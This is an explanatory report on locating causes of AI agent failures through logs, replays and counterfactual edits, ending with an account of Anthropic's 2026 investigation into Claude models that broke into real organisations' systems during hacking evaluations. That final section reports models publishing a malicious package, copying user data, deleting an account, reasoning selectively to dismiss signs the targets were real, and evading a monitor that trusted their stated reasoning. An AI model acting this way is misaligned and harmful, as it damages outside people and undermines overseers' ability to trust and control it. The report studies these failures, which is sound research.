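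When GPT-4o read TraceElephant's outputs all at once, without inputs or metadata, it found the right component in 51 per cent of cases and the right step in 16 per cent. On Who&When, the same model found the right component in 51 to 54 per cent of cases and the right step in 12.5 to 13.5 per cent. The two sets of failures therefore seem about equally hard when the inputs are missing, which makes it less likely that TraceElephant's better results with full traces come from easier cases.

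### Detecting a failure without locating it

A log can contain enough information to detect a failure but not enough to locate its cause. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) measures the two separately with a set of artificial traces. In each trace, a nine-component workflow must update a particular record. In the faulty runs, one component selects a reference to the wrong record, but the reference is valid, so nothing fails at that point. Some steps later, another component looks up the reference, the tool updates the wrong record without an error, and a final check finds the mismatch.

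Zhu and Pu planted each fault, so they knew its origin. They made 216 faulty and 96 clean traces and gave five models several versions of each. The table reports detection as an F1 score, which combines the share of faults a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The ranges cover the five models.

| Version of the trace | Detection | Correct origin step |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.3–100% | 33.8–97.2% |
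| All content replaced by a placeholder | 78.9–100% | at most 0.5% |
| Metadata, or fields compatible with OpenTelemetry or OpenInference | 99.5–100% | at most 0.5% |
| Only event types, statuses and links | 82.7–100% | 0% |

With the metadata version and the two compatible versions, about 98 per cent or more of the answers named the step where the wrong record changed. That change was the most visible sign of trouble, but it came well after the mistake.

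Zhu and Pu used the same small set of fields for both standards and left out the message content that OpenTelemetry allows and OpenInference stores by default. A developer who enabled every option would have had a much fuller record, so the result doesn't show how useful the two standards can be.

Further tests removed one type of information at a time. Without the field that showed which reference a component had selected, all five models scored zero. Some loss was unavoidable because the benchmark's faults come in pairs that differ only in which component made the wrong selection. Removing the field makes the two traces in each pair identical, so no method could be right more than half the time on average. The models scored below this limit because they nearly always chose the step where the reference took effect.

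More information did not always help. When Zhu and Pu removed the tool inputs and state changes, four of the five models located the fault's origin at least as well as before. These details described consequences of the fault and may have led the models to choose later steps.

These traces are much tidier than real ones. Nearly all have the same kind of fault, and the decisive evidence is in a single field. In a pilot with a second kind of fault, also artificial, GPT-5.6 Sol located 92 per cent of 25 origins with the full trace and none without the faulty decision. When the five models read 218 of TraceElephant's real failures, they found the decisive step in only 9.6 to 24.3 per cent of cases with the full version, and in none with the content removed. The content still helped, but accuracy was far below the 97 per cent reached on the artificial traces. Zhu and Pu had also cut the middle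 out of every request longer than 3,000 characters, which may help explain why newer models did no better here than GPT-4o had with the complete requests, although the prompts and methods differed too.

### When the record is insufficient

An auditor can't tell two causes apart if both would have left the same record. With only the developer's log of the late parcel, for example, an auditor should report that the log doesn't establish whether the model received the "delayed" field, and should look for the stored request or the harness's size limit.

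In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) formalize audits of rules that a program can check, such as a requirement for human approval before a certain tool runs. An audit can reach three verdicts: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or the record is insufficient to decide. They prove that if checking a rule requires a field that is missing from every relevant step, the verdict must be that the record is insufficient, however many events the log contains. For example, a log of a million tool calls with no approval field cannot be used to determine whether anyone approved them.

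Language models that do this work often fail to give the third verdict when it is warranted. Zhu and Pu gave the five models pairs of byte-identical traces that had different origins, and told them to say when the evidence was insufficient. The table shows how often each model named a single origin anyway. In the second column, the prompt also told the model to rule out the alternatives first.

| Model | Basic instruction | Told to rule out alternatives |
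|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% |

These figures come from detailed records. When Zhu and Pu used much sparser but equally ambiguous records, no model named an origin. A detailed log can apparently give a false impression of being complete. The stricter prompt also increased the share of answerable cases that GPT-5.6 Sol declined to answer, from 24 to 34 per cent.

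### The cost in space and privacy

If each step adds c bytes to the history, and the harness saves the whole history at every one of T steps, the total is

c + 2c + … + Tc = cT(T + 1)/2

so doubling the length of a run roughly quadruples the storage. Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Footprint*, measured what eight agent frameworks leave on disk with the settings their own documentation describes. Ten tasks required agents to answer questions about 600 kilobytes of documents. A separate test had them reread a small file up to 200 times, to find the exponent α in the relation storage ∝ T^α. The researchers also scored each framework from 0 to 3 on whether someone could rebuild the conversation history that the model received at a given step. Five of the eight frameworks appear below.

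| Framework | Stored per task | Growth exponent α | History score | Stored without repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 5.10 MB | 1.74 | 3 | 0.50 MB |
| AutoGen | 2.49 MB | 1.95 | 3 | 0.07 MB |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 0.33 MB | 0.73 | 3 | 0.07 MB |
| CrewAI | 0.32 MB | 1.20 | 1 | 0.05 MB |
| SmolAgents | 0 | – | 0 | – |

OpenAI's framework and CrewAI take up almost the same space, but only OpenAI's framework keeps a complete history. LangGraph needs 15 times as much space as OpenAI's framework for the same score, although its records may also support other functions, such as recovery after a crash. Storing each distinct piece of text once and replacing repeats with references made the records 4.8 to 32.7 times smaller (last column) and left every history score unchanged. Ordinary tools may not achieve these savings, because databases split long texts across pages and JSON changes some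 of their characters. A check of LangGraph's raw files found almost no repetition, although the content inside them appeared about 12 times over.

The history score does not cover tool definitions or settings, so a full record of each request would be somewhat larger. Real tasks can also be far bigger than these. In a supply-chain system that Yu and colleagues examined, the median task left 715 kilobytes of data, but one left 131 megabytes.

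Recording takes little time. Nian and colleagues describe a program that checks each tool call against a policy and stores a signed record of it. Each record contains a hash of the previous one, so later tampering can be detected. Checking and recording added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. The program records tool calls and their outputs, but not the model's full input.

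Privacy is a harder problem than storage space, because a complete input contains whatever the user typed and the tools returned. OpenTelemetry warns that recorded messages are likely to include personal information, which is one reason a company might leave them out. TraceElephant avoided most of this problem by using public test tasks and a browser with no personal history, and its traces were then filtered and inspected by hand. A company with real customers can't limit its recordings to public test tasks.

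Removing all the content protects users, but Zhu and Pu found that it also removes nearly everything that would help locate a fault. Selective redaction might be a reasonable compromise. To investigate the late parcel, an auditor needs to know whether the "delayed" field was in the model's input, but doesn't need the customer's address. Nian and colleagues suggest selective recording and restricted access, among other measures, but acknowledge that they haven't established which would preserve enough detail for an audit.

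### When the logs are missing

Sometimes only the agents' final text survives, for instance because someone pasted it into a report. *Auditable Agents* describes experiments on what an auditor can still recover from that text, using a method from *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026). Each agent in a team has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words as it writes. A reader won't notice, but an auditor with all the keys can scan the text for the resulting statistical patterns and estimate which agent wrote each part.

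In teams of four to six agents, the method assigned 82 to 87 per cent of tokens to the right agent. The researchers also removed all the names from Who&When transcripts, used the method to restore them, and then tried to identify the agent responsible for each failure. They succeeded in 21.5 to 24.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 4.2 per cent for other methods. The same group developed and tested the method, and no outside team has repeated the tests.

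The word "recovery" overstates what this method does. It works only if every agent was already marking its text when it wrote it, so it can't be applied to an ordinary run whose logs have disappeared. Even with the marks, it recovers only who wrote each passage and in what order, not what any agent had received. If the online shop had used it, an auditor could have confirmed that the support agent wrote "on time", but could not have determined whether the word "delayed" had been in that agent's context.

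## How can one test whether a gap in the input caused the failure?

Suppose an auditor has rebuilt the shop agent's input and confirmed that "delayed: true" was missing. The agent might have made the false promise even with that line in its context. The auditor can test this by restoring the line and resampling the agent's response.

### Why reading the trace is not enough

As in Zhu and Pu's artificial traces, the most visible error often comes after the one that caused the failure. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues call this downstream contamination in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). In their example, a web agent's wrong click at step 12 looks less serious than its later failed attempts to recover.

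Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested whether language models can find the decisive step in a failed run by reading its trace. They took 107 failed runs by two open-weight coding agents, restarted the agents from intermediate points, and estimated the chance of success from each point, which should fall at a step that caused the failure. Four leading models read the traces and labelled the first mistake, but for 66 per cent of their labels the chance of success did not fall at that step. The models named the decisive step in only 7 of 188 answers. The newest models also found mistakes in 8 of 10 and 10 of 10 successful runs.

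Human labels can be doubtful too. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rechecked 29 failures from the Who&When benchmark and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. In seven of those 14 cases, it found no clear error at the labelled step.

Counting labels over many runs does not solve the problem if one kind of case dominates the collection. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, examined how malicious instructions reached agents in a safety benchmark of 24,000 runs. Responses from online services carried 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks, but they also carried the attack in 84.6 per cent of the test cases that could be classified, so the high share alone does not show that agents trust services too much. After adjustment for the type of attack and risk, the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for services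 as for local files, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data do not show whether the route made any difference.

### The intervention test

To test a suspected gap, an auditor takes these steps:

1. Define the failure precisely enough that a program or an independent reader can recognise it.
2. Restore everything the agent could read or change just before the decision, including files and databases as well as the context.
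3. Make a second version of the context that differs only in the suspected part.
4. Run the same model many times from each version, with the same settings.
5. Compare the failure rates.

If x is the restored state, z the original context and z⁺ the context with the missing information added, then

effect of the gap = P(failure | z, x) − P(failure | z⁺, x)

The runs from z are the unedited control. They have to go through the same restoration as the edited runs, because restarting an agent can itself change what happens. The recorded run can't serve as the control because the auditor chose it for having failed.

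Another version of the context should add irrelevant text of the same length and in the same place as the missing information. If this also reduces failures, the improvement may come from adding text rather than from the information in it. This is plausible because models in an earlier experiment corrected false claims more often when brackets set the claims apart.

After editing the input, one has to resume the agent from that point, because changing only the text of a finished trace would not show whether the agent would have noticed the problem and recovered. *When Failures Propagate* (2026), a study of agents that search for evidence in several rounds, replaces the evidence in one round and resumes the agent at the next.

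### A worked example

In this invented example, the shop's agent fails if it promises delivery on Friday without qualification. The irrelevant line is 13 characters long, the same length as the missing one.

| Version of the context | Runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Original, cut at 2,000 characters | 20 | 12 |
| With "gift_wrap: no" added | 20 | 11 |
| With "delayed: true" restored | 20 | 2 |

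Restoring the line lowers the failure rate from 60 to 10 per cent, a difference of 50 percentage points. With only 20 runs of each version, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 21 to 70 points by Newcombe's method, which suits small samples. If restoring the line had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur in about 2 of 1,000 such experiments (Fisher's exact test). The irrelevant line has almost no effect, so the restored line's content probably explains the improvement.

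The result makes it probable, but not certain, that the missing line caused the recorded failure. If the true rates are 60 and 10 per cent, the chance that restoring the line would have prevented that failure is at least

(0.6 − 0.1) / 0.6 ≈ 83 per cent

Sampling error makes this figure uncertain as well, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly 35 to 96 per cent.

The test also does not show that truncation was the only problem. In 8 of the 20 original runs, the agent avoided the false promise without the line, and telling it that text had been cut might have raised that number. Ma and colleagues found that several edits could each repair the same failed task. The two failures with the line restored need another explanation, such as an instruction that outweighed it. All 60 runs concern one reply about one order, so they do not show how many of the shop's other complaints come from truncation.

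Smaller effects require many more runs. For failure rates near 50 per cent, the number of runs needed for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference d, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, is approximately

n ≈ 3.9 / d²

Detecting a difference of 50 points takes about 16 runs, while 20 points takes about 98 and 10 points about 390. If an auditor runs each version five times and finds no difference, the gap may still have contributed to the failure.

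### Recovery by chance

An agent that failed once may succeed on a second attempt without any edit. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that a developer with one failed run may be unable to tell a real defect from an unlucky sample or a temporary condition of the environment. *Before the Fall* replayed 25 failed runs by small tool-using agents and compared the chance of failure partway through with the chance from the start. Seven runs gave unstable results. In five, the problem was already there at the start, which suggests that the agent could not do the task. Only the other 13 had a later point at which failure became more likely.

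*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) is a benchmark with an unedited control. Agents handle refunds, recalls and damaged stock in a simulated online shop. When an agent fails, another model reads the trace and may replace one action. The software replays the earlier actions and checks that every tool result matches the original byte for byte. The agent then continues five times after the replacement and five times after its original action, which is the control. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

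Agents rarely recovered from the 62 failures in the benchmark. When restarted just before their first irreversible action, such as a refund, they succeeded 3.5 per cent of the time on average. When restarted from random steps with no correction, however, they succeeded 27.7 per cent of the time, so a control has to start at the same step as the edit. In one task, the original action at step 43 led to success in one run out of five, while Grok 4.7's replacement led to success in all five. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead replaced the action at step 42, and successes fell from three out of five to none.

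Some of the replacements tested observation gaps directly. In 419 cases the replacement made the agent read something it had skipped, such as a document or an order, and this raised success by 41 points on average. In 373 cases the replacement redid the faulty operation, and this raised success by 46.5 points. Canale and Soulis designed these tasks so that one overlooked fact would change the right action, so missing information probably matters more here than in ordinary work.

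A rerun can also avoid the original failure but fail in another way. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, collected 536 failures from three multi-agent systems. Complete reruns reproduced the same failure 68 per cent of the time, but even with three attempts, no method based on complete reruns repaired more than 6.9 per cent of the failures. So most reruns that escaped the original failure must have failed differently. An auditor who checks only whether the original error disappears would mistake many of these reruns for repairs.

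Luan and colleagues then held the earlier part of each run fixed. Like Nakajima's replay software, theirs returns the recorded results and stops at any mismatch, but from a chosen step onwards it lets the system run live. This raised the share of replays that reproduced the original failure to 81 per cent. The failure still did not recur in the rest, although the team had set the model's temperature to zero, which is supposed to minimise randomness.

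A single edit at a suspicious step, with the earlier steps left unchanged, repaired 20 per cent of the failures. The edit also included an explanation of what had gone wrong, so the gain combines the effects of choosing the right step and giving the agent useful advice.

### The standard that Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose

In November 2026 Pakhomov and Nijkamp, researchers at Salesforce, proposed a standard for claims that something in an agent's history caused it to fail. Anyone making such a claim should restore the state from before the decision, change only the feature of the history said to have caused the failure, and let the same agent continue. They can instead use a less demanding method of attribution if its results have matched those of such tests on a representative set of cases. The standard includes four kinds of edit.

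| Edit | What changes | An example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Healed history | Correct text replaces an error or a gap | Restore "delayed: true" |
| Provenance swap | The words stay the same but appear to come from another source | Present the order record as a customer's message |
| Placebo | Harmless text of the same length replaces the suspect text | Replace an earlier complaint with small talk |
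| Counterfactual injection | An error or outdated value appears where there was none | Put an old delivery date into a run that went well |

The first and last edits complement each other. Removing the problem from a failed run shows whether the agent would have succeeded without it, and adding the problem to a successful run shows whether it is enough to cause a failure. The experiment that removed a rule from a summary and then restored it did both.

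The standard also requires a replay certificate, a measurement of how often the restored state, with no edit, behaves like the original. For some claims the two must match exactly at every step, while for others they need only lead to similar outcomes equally often, within a margin the researcher set in advance. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found neither kind of certificate in the existing methods they examined.

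### Identical snapshots that behaved differently

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also tested whether a perfect copy of the saved state is enough. They used a simulated tool environment and replaced the language model with a fixed program, so that a model's randomness could not affect the result. The program followed the correct solution and retried whenever a tool failed. Tools failed at random in 5 or 20 per cent of calls. At 24 points the researchers saved a snapshot, restored it five times, and confirmed with hashes that the copies were identical. They then compared what happened after each restore with the live run. For each comparison, the table shows the number of states, out of 24, in which the two sides differed.

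| Comparison | 5% tool failures | 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Two fresh runs with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a state rebuilt by replaying the recorded steps | 0 | 0 |
| Five restored snapshots with one another | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a restored snapshot | 9 | 20 |
| Live run and a snapshot that includes the random stream's position | 0 | 0 |

The cause was the environment's random number generator. At each tool call, the environment took the next number in the seeded sequence to decide whether the tool would fail. By the time of the snapshot, the live run had used part of the sequence, but the snapshot did not record how much. The restored copies all started from the same wrong place, so they matched one another but not the live run. When the researchers also saved and restored the position in the sequence, every difference disappeared.

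Comparing restored copies with each other needs no live run, but here it would have passed a faulty method in all 24 states when the copies shared a seed. The check would have worked better without a shared seed, because the copies then disagreed with one another in 17 of the 24 states at the lower failure rate and 22 at the higher.

Checking the final results would also have missed the problem, because the program retried each failed call and so reached the same result in every state. A language model might respond differently to an unexpected tool failure, for example by giving up or trying another tool, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test this.

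They found another silent fault in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone apps. They restored the database files from a copy, but the software kept using the old version in memory and gave no error. Hashing the restored state revealed the fault, and after a fix the replays matched in all five tasks. Min and colleagues also used AppWorld for their compaction experiments. They confirmed that both versions of each run began with the same recorded commands, but did not check whether those commands led to the same state.

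### Harm already done to the environment

Editing only the agent's history does not undo its earlier actions in the environment. Suppose the shop's agent concludes that the parcel is on time and cancels a replacement a colleague had ordered. Two steps later, it tells the customer that nothing more can be done. If an auditor restores the missing line "delayed: true" to the history just before that message, the agent may still fail because the replacement no longer exists. The auditor could then wrongly conclude that the missing line did not matter.

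Let h and s be the history and the environment as they were, and h′ and s′ what they would have been without the gap. Then

effect of what the agent reads now = P(failure | h, s) − P(failure | h′, s)
total effect of the gap = P(failure | h, s) − P(failure | h′, s′)

The first comparison can also put the agent in a situation that would never arise naturally. The auditor might edit the history to show that the agent kept the replacement order while the database still lists it as cancelled, and the test itself would then cause the agent's confusion. To measure the total effect, the auditor has to restart before the cancellation or repair the database along with the history.

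Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix several bugs in succession. The agents fixed 58.9 per cent of the bugs when the software reset the code to a correct version before each new bug, but 36.5 per cent when they had to continue from their own earlier code. Correcting only the agents' record of their earlier work would have left the faulty code in place.

### Four methods compared

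Several tools rerun agents after an edit. DoVer appeared in December 2025, and *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) followed in June 2026. Liu and colleagues released a fourth tool, Who&When Pro, in July 2026, and *ReCast* (2026) describes and uses it.

| Method | What it edits | What the researchers measured | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoVer | The lead agent's plan or its instructions to other agents | 18 to 28% of edited attempts succeeded on web and research tasks, 49% on maths problems | The system can save and reload its state, and the other agents can carry out the new instruction |
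| REFLECT | Adds a repair message at the suspected step | The best accuracy at locating errors on four benchmarks, among methods using the same model as auditor | The resumed conversation matches the original situation |
| Causal Agent Replay | An action, a tool result, the history or the model, or it simply redraws the decision | Recovery of known causes in two artificial examples | Tools give repeatable results and have no lasting side effects |
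| Who&When Pro | Inserts one error into a successful run | 12,326 failed runs with a known agent, step and type of error | The replay before the error is exact, and inserted errors resemble natural ones |

**DoVer** divides a failed run into attempts, starting a new one wherever the lead agent made a new plan. For each attempt, a language model proposes what went wrong and writes an edit to test the idea. DoVer then reloads the saved state and runs the edited version three times. The diagnosis counts as validated if at least two runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents carry out the edit in at least two runs but make no real progress. On 99 attempts at research questions from the GAIA benchmark, Ma and colleagues validated 16 diagnoses, partly validated 5, refuted 21 and could not decide on 57.

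Many tests were inconclusive because the agents could not carry out the edit's instructions. In one test, the lead agent told a web-browsing agent to jump to the end of an article, but that agent could only scroll one screen at a time. After the researchers gave it a tool for jumping to the end and improved its handling of PDF files, edits solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

DoVer's rule for validation doesn't compare edited runs with unedited ones. In the shop benchmark, agents that restarted from random steps recovered roughly 28 per cent of the time on average. If an agent in DoVer's tests had the same chance of recovering without an edit, at least two of three runs would succeed about 19 per cent of the time, which is close to the share of diagnoses that DoVer validated on its harder tasks. The chance of recovery without an edit may be much lower on those tasks, since two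 other methods, which asked the system to reconsider after it had finished, rescued none of 26 failed cases. Unedited reruns from the same saved states would measure that chance.

REFLECT uses the result of each replay to revise the diagnosis that prompted it. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, it includes both placebo messages and repairs at the wrong step, which makes its design stronger than DoVer's in this respect. It reports no measurement of replay fidelity and does not explain how it restores the earlier state.

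Causal Agent Replay can find the decision that led to a failure even when the auditor doesn't suspect a particular cause. It reruns the agent from a given step, with the context up to that step unchanged, and counts how often the failure disappears. Every later step is rerun too, so starting from an irrelevant early step can appear to help because it gives the agent a second chance at the decision that mattered. Shah therefore selects the latest step from which rerunning still significantly reduces failure. An auditor could use this rule to find the decision and then edit the context there.

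Shah also deals with failures that need two things to go wrong. In one artificial example, each of two steps goes wrong 30 per cent of the time when redrawn, and the run fails only if both do. Both went wrong in the observed run. Redrawing either step alone would reduce the failure rate from 100 to 30 per cent, so each seems responsible for 70 points. But redrawing both reduces it to 0.3² = 9 per cent, a total of only 91 points. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, averages each step's contribution over both orders in which one could fix them:

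½ [(0.3 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.3)] = 0.455

Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45. The same problem would arise with the late parcel if the agent made its false promise only when both the "delayed" field and a truncation notice were missing. Two auditors could each test a different gap and each attribute most of the failures to it. The method has passed only such artificial tests so far.

**Who&When Pro** instead starts with a successful run. It replays the run up to some step, inserts an error, and keeps the result only if the run then fails. This labels the cause much more reliably than reading traces does, because the error was inserted deliberately. A replay might also fail by chance, so the labels are most reliable where unedited replays nearly always succeed. The collection contains 18 types of error, including errors of perception and reasoning. It can test whether an auditor finds an inserted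 error, but not how often such errors occur in real use.

### Models that do not repeat their outputs

Most companies use models that run on a provider's servers, where the same request can produce different responses. Shah explains that even at temperature zero, the output can change because of small rounding differences that depend on how many requests the server processes together. Developers cannot set the temperature on some recent models. A model that runs alone on a local machine with a fixed seed can produce exactly the same response to the same request each time.

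Pakhomov and Nijkamp observed this difference on a small scale. They sent a hosted model identical requests with the same seed, and none of the four pairs of responses matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched. The hosted service may have ignored the seed, and four pairs are too few to estimate a rate.

It may therefore be impossible to certify that a hosted model replays exactly, but an auditor can still check whether the environment does by replacing the model with a scripted program. For the model itself, the auditor has to compare how often each outcome occurs in restored and live runs. Showing that the two behave alike takes more data than detecting a large effect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp estimate that showing this within a margin of 5 points would require about 1,500 independent pairs of runs.

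After a real incident, there is only one live run to compare with. If restored runs often lead to the same action, the restoration is plausible, but a single live run cannot show that each outcome is as likely in the restored runs as it was in the original situation. Developers can prepare by measuring how closely replays match live runs on test tasks with the same harness and provider. During the test, alternating between edited and unedited runs would prevent a change on the provider's side from affecting only one version.

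The provider may also have replaced the model since the incident, in which case the experiment tests how the new model responds to the old context. Companies that use open-weight models can avoid this by keeping a copy of the model. A provider can keep copies of its own models and can also edit the exact inputs they received, as Anthropic did with transcripts of Claude's intrusions into real systems.

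## Did a false instruction cause Claude's intrusions into real systems in 2026?

In July 2026 Anthropic had to explain why its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. It had transcripts of the runs and could resample the models, yet it published two different explanations within six weeks. The first mainly blamed false information in the models' context. The second put more weight on how the models interpreted evidence and how readily they risked harm.

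### The four incidents

The models were attempting capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which the participant breaks into a practice machine to retrieve hidden information, the flag. Anthropic uses these exercises to measure a model's hacking ability, so it runs them without the filters that protect its released products. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the practice machines in fact had a live connection, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

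| Model | How it left the exercise | What it did to real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It found early on that it could reach the internet and built its plan around that | It published a malicious package in a public software repository, where 15 outside systems installed it, and then entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and it searched for the target elsewhere | It broke into an outside company's system, later recognised the company as real, and stopped |
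| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag, then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target | It copied user data and, in at least one run, deleted a user's account |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target and could not quit the task | It entered another organisation's system and read one person's personal information |

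Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July and the fourth on 9 September, after a wider search of its records. Each of the seven runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Every run began with an observation gap because the context contained a false statement about the network and no statement of scope. The gap began to narrow once tool results arrived from the real internet, since many of them contained signs of their origin. The two diagnoses differ mainly on how the models handled those signs.

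### The July diagnosis

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The prompt had told the models they had no internet access, so they assumed, "arguably reasonably" in Anthropic's view, that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. Practice networks often include realistic details, so a realistic target is weak evidence that an exercise has reached real systems. The models also pursued only the task they were given.

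In its July post, Anthropic did criticise the models. It said the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, and it reported that Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognising that the system was real. Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without prompting, but it warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

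A month later, Anthropic had partly changed its position. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and recklessness, but said the set-up had also contributed. It left open whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that the systems were real.

### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) describes two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it tends to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

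The July diagnosis had relied on the models' written reasoning, in which they regularly called the internet a simulation. In September Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". An automated monitor had a similar weakness. It flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50 per cent when it was given only the actions and tool results.

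For the reassessment, the researchers read the models' reasoning more thoroughly and also used methods that do not assume it is accurate. They paused the transcripts to question the models, resampled from edited versions, and examined the models' internal activity. They gave Mythos 5 the most attention because its behaviour worried them most.

### Evidence shown alone

Mythos 5 reached the internet at about action 30 of 1,881 and had settled on its plan by action 69. Soon afterwards it wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then decided that it was probably on a simulated internet, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was in fact the correct year.

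To find out whether the model could recognise signs that the systems were real, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the run on its own. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the original run, the model clearly identified evidence as real in only three cases, about 1 per cent. It described the outputs as part of the simulation for 72 per cent of actions and didn't address the question for 27 per cent.

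The two figures are not fully comparable. The researchers asked the copies whether each output was real, whereas the original model had to raise the question itself. Showing each output alone also removed the false statement that there was no internet access, and a careful reader who had received that statement would need more evidence to conclude that the network was real. The usual rule for updating a belief is

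odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio of each new sign

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the sign is on a real network than on a simulated one. Suppose the prompt left only a 1 per cent chance of a real connection, which is odds of 1 to 99. Seven independent signs, each twice as likely on a real network, would multiply those odds by 2⁷ = 128 and raise the chance to 56 per cent. The signs in the actual run were not independent, since one very elaborate simulation could produce many of them. Even so, they should have moved the model's judgement towards a real network, and its reasoning often went the other way. When outside security scanners installed its package, for example, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise. It also never tested systematically whether the network was real.

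Mythos 5's answers to inserted questions changed over the run. Shortly after it committed to its plan, up to about 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. By action 250, about 15 per cent did. The share fell to nearly zero after the harness first compacted the history, at about action 870, and was still near zero when the model published the package. After a second compaction, at about action 1,690, it rose to around 40 per cent. Anthropic notes these sudden changes but does not explain them. The first summary may have recorded the simulation as fact and the second may not have, which someone with both summaries could check.

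Other answers also depended on things unrelated to whether the network was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13 per cent of the time in ordinary follow-up questions and 27 per cent when the question included a promise that no operator would read the reply. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, then lowered this to 1 or 2 per cent when asked why it was going ahead.

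Tools for interpreting the model's internal activity gave weaker evidence. For 44 of the 234 actions in which the model reasoned that the environment was a simulation, its internal activity included a signal that the environment was real. These tools can produce false readings, and Anthropic regards the results as inconclusive.

### Edited evidence

The researchers next changed what Mythos 5 had received and measured what it did. They resampled five turns from action 58, when the model was still exploring, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to its plan. In some versions they added cues that the network was real, such as signs of a live production system, and in others they added cues that it was fake.

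At action 67, cues that the target was real raised the share of runs in which the model said it might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. The model acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of runs with either kind of cue or none. At action 58 it did so in 74 to 89 per cent of runs across the three conditions, and the cues had no significant effect. In one run the model wrote that it was looking at the real thing or "a very complete simulation", and that it was "proceeding regardless". The cues were therefore close to what an auditor would call unused information for the action, although they strongly affected what the model wrote.

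This result is hard to explain by a false belief alone. Publishing a malicious package could harm strangers, while stopping would only leave an exercise unsolved, so a careful agent would stop if it thought there was even a modest chance that the target was real. Biased reasoning can make an agent underestimate that chance. Recklessness is a separate fault, in which the agent goes ahead despite estimating a chance high enough that it should stop.

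Mythos 5 did change its behaviour when the researchers made a blunter edit, adding a line to a tool result stating that the host was live on the public internet. It never continued with its original way of publishing the package, and in 22 per cent of these runs it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead.

The researchers also inserted a user message reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. They varied the number of model turns between this reminder and the point where they resampled.

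| Turns between the reminder and the resampled action | Runs that stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues a course of action mainly because it has already started. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. This effect resembles the earlier finding that a user's instruction has more effect right after a summary than at the start of a long history.

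However, the experiment is a poor guide to what a scope statement in the original prompt would have done. When the reminder came three turns earlier, the context also contained three turns in which the model had continued despite it, which could suggest that the reminder didn't apply. A statement at the start could have influenced every later turn, including the choice of plan.

### Two models that could not finish or quit

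The internal research model worked on its assigned target until the target shut down. It then spent about 50,000 tokens considering whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It classified 31 per cent of its evidence from this period as signs of a real network, while fresh copies that received each piece alone classified 66 per cent that way. When the researchers replayed the deliberation, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75 per cent of the time. Unlike Mythos 5, it readily admitted bias, conceding it at least in part in every answer about its reasoning.

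Resampling made this model's decision to stop, which had been a hopeful sign in July, look more like luck. When rerun from the point where it recognised a real company, the model backed off within 10 actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If each further set of 10 actions gave the same independent chance of stopping, the model would have about even odds of stopping within 120 actions. If the same causes kept it going from one set to the next, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

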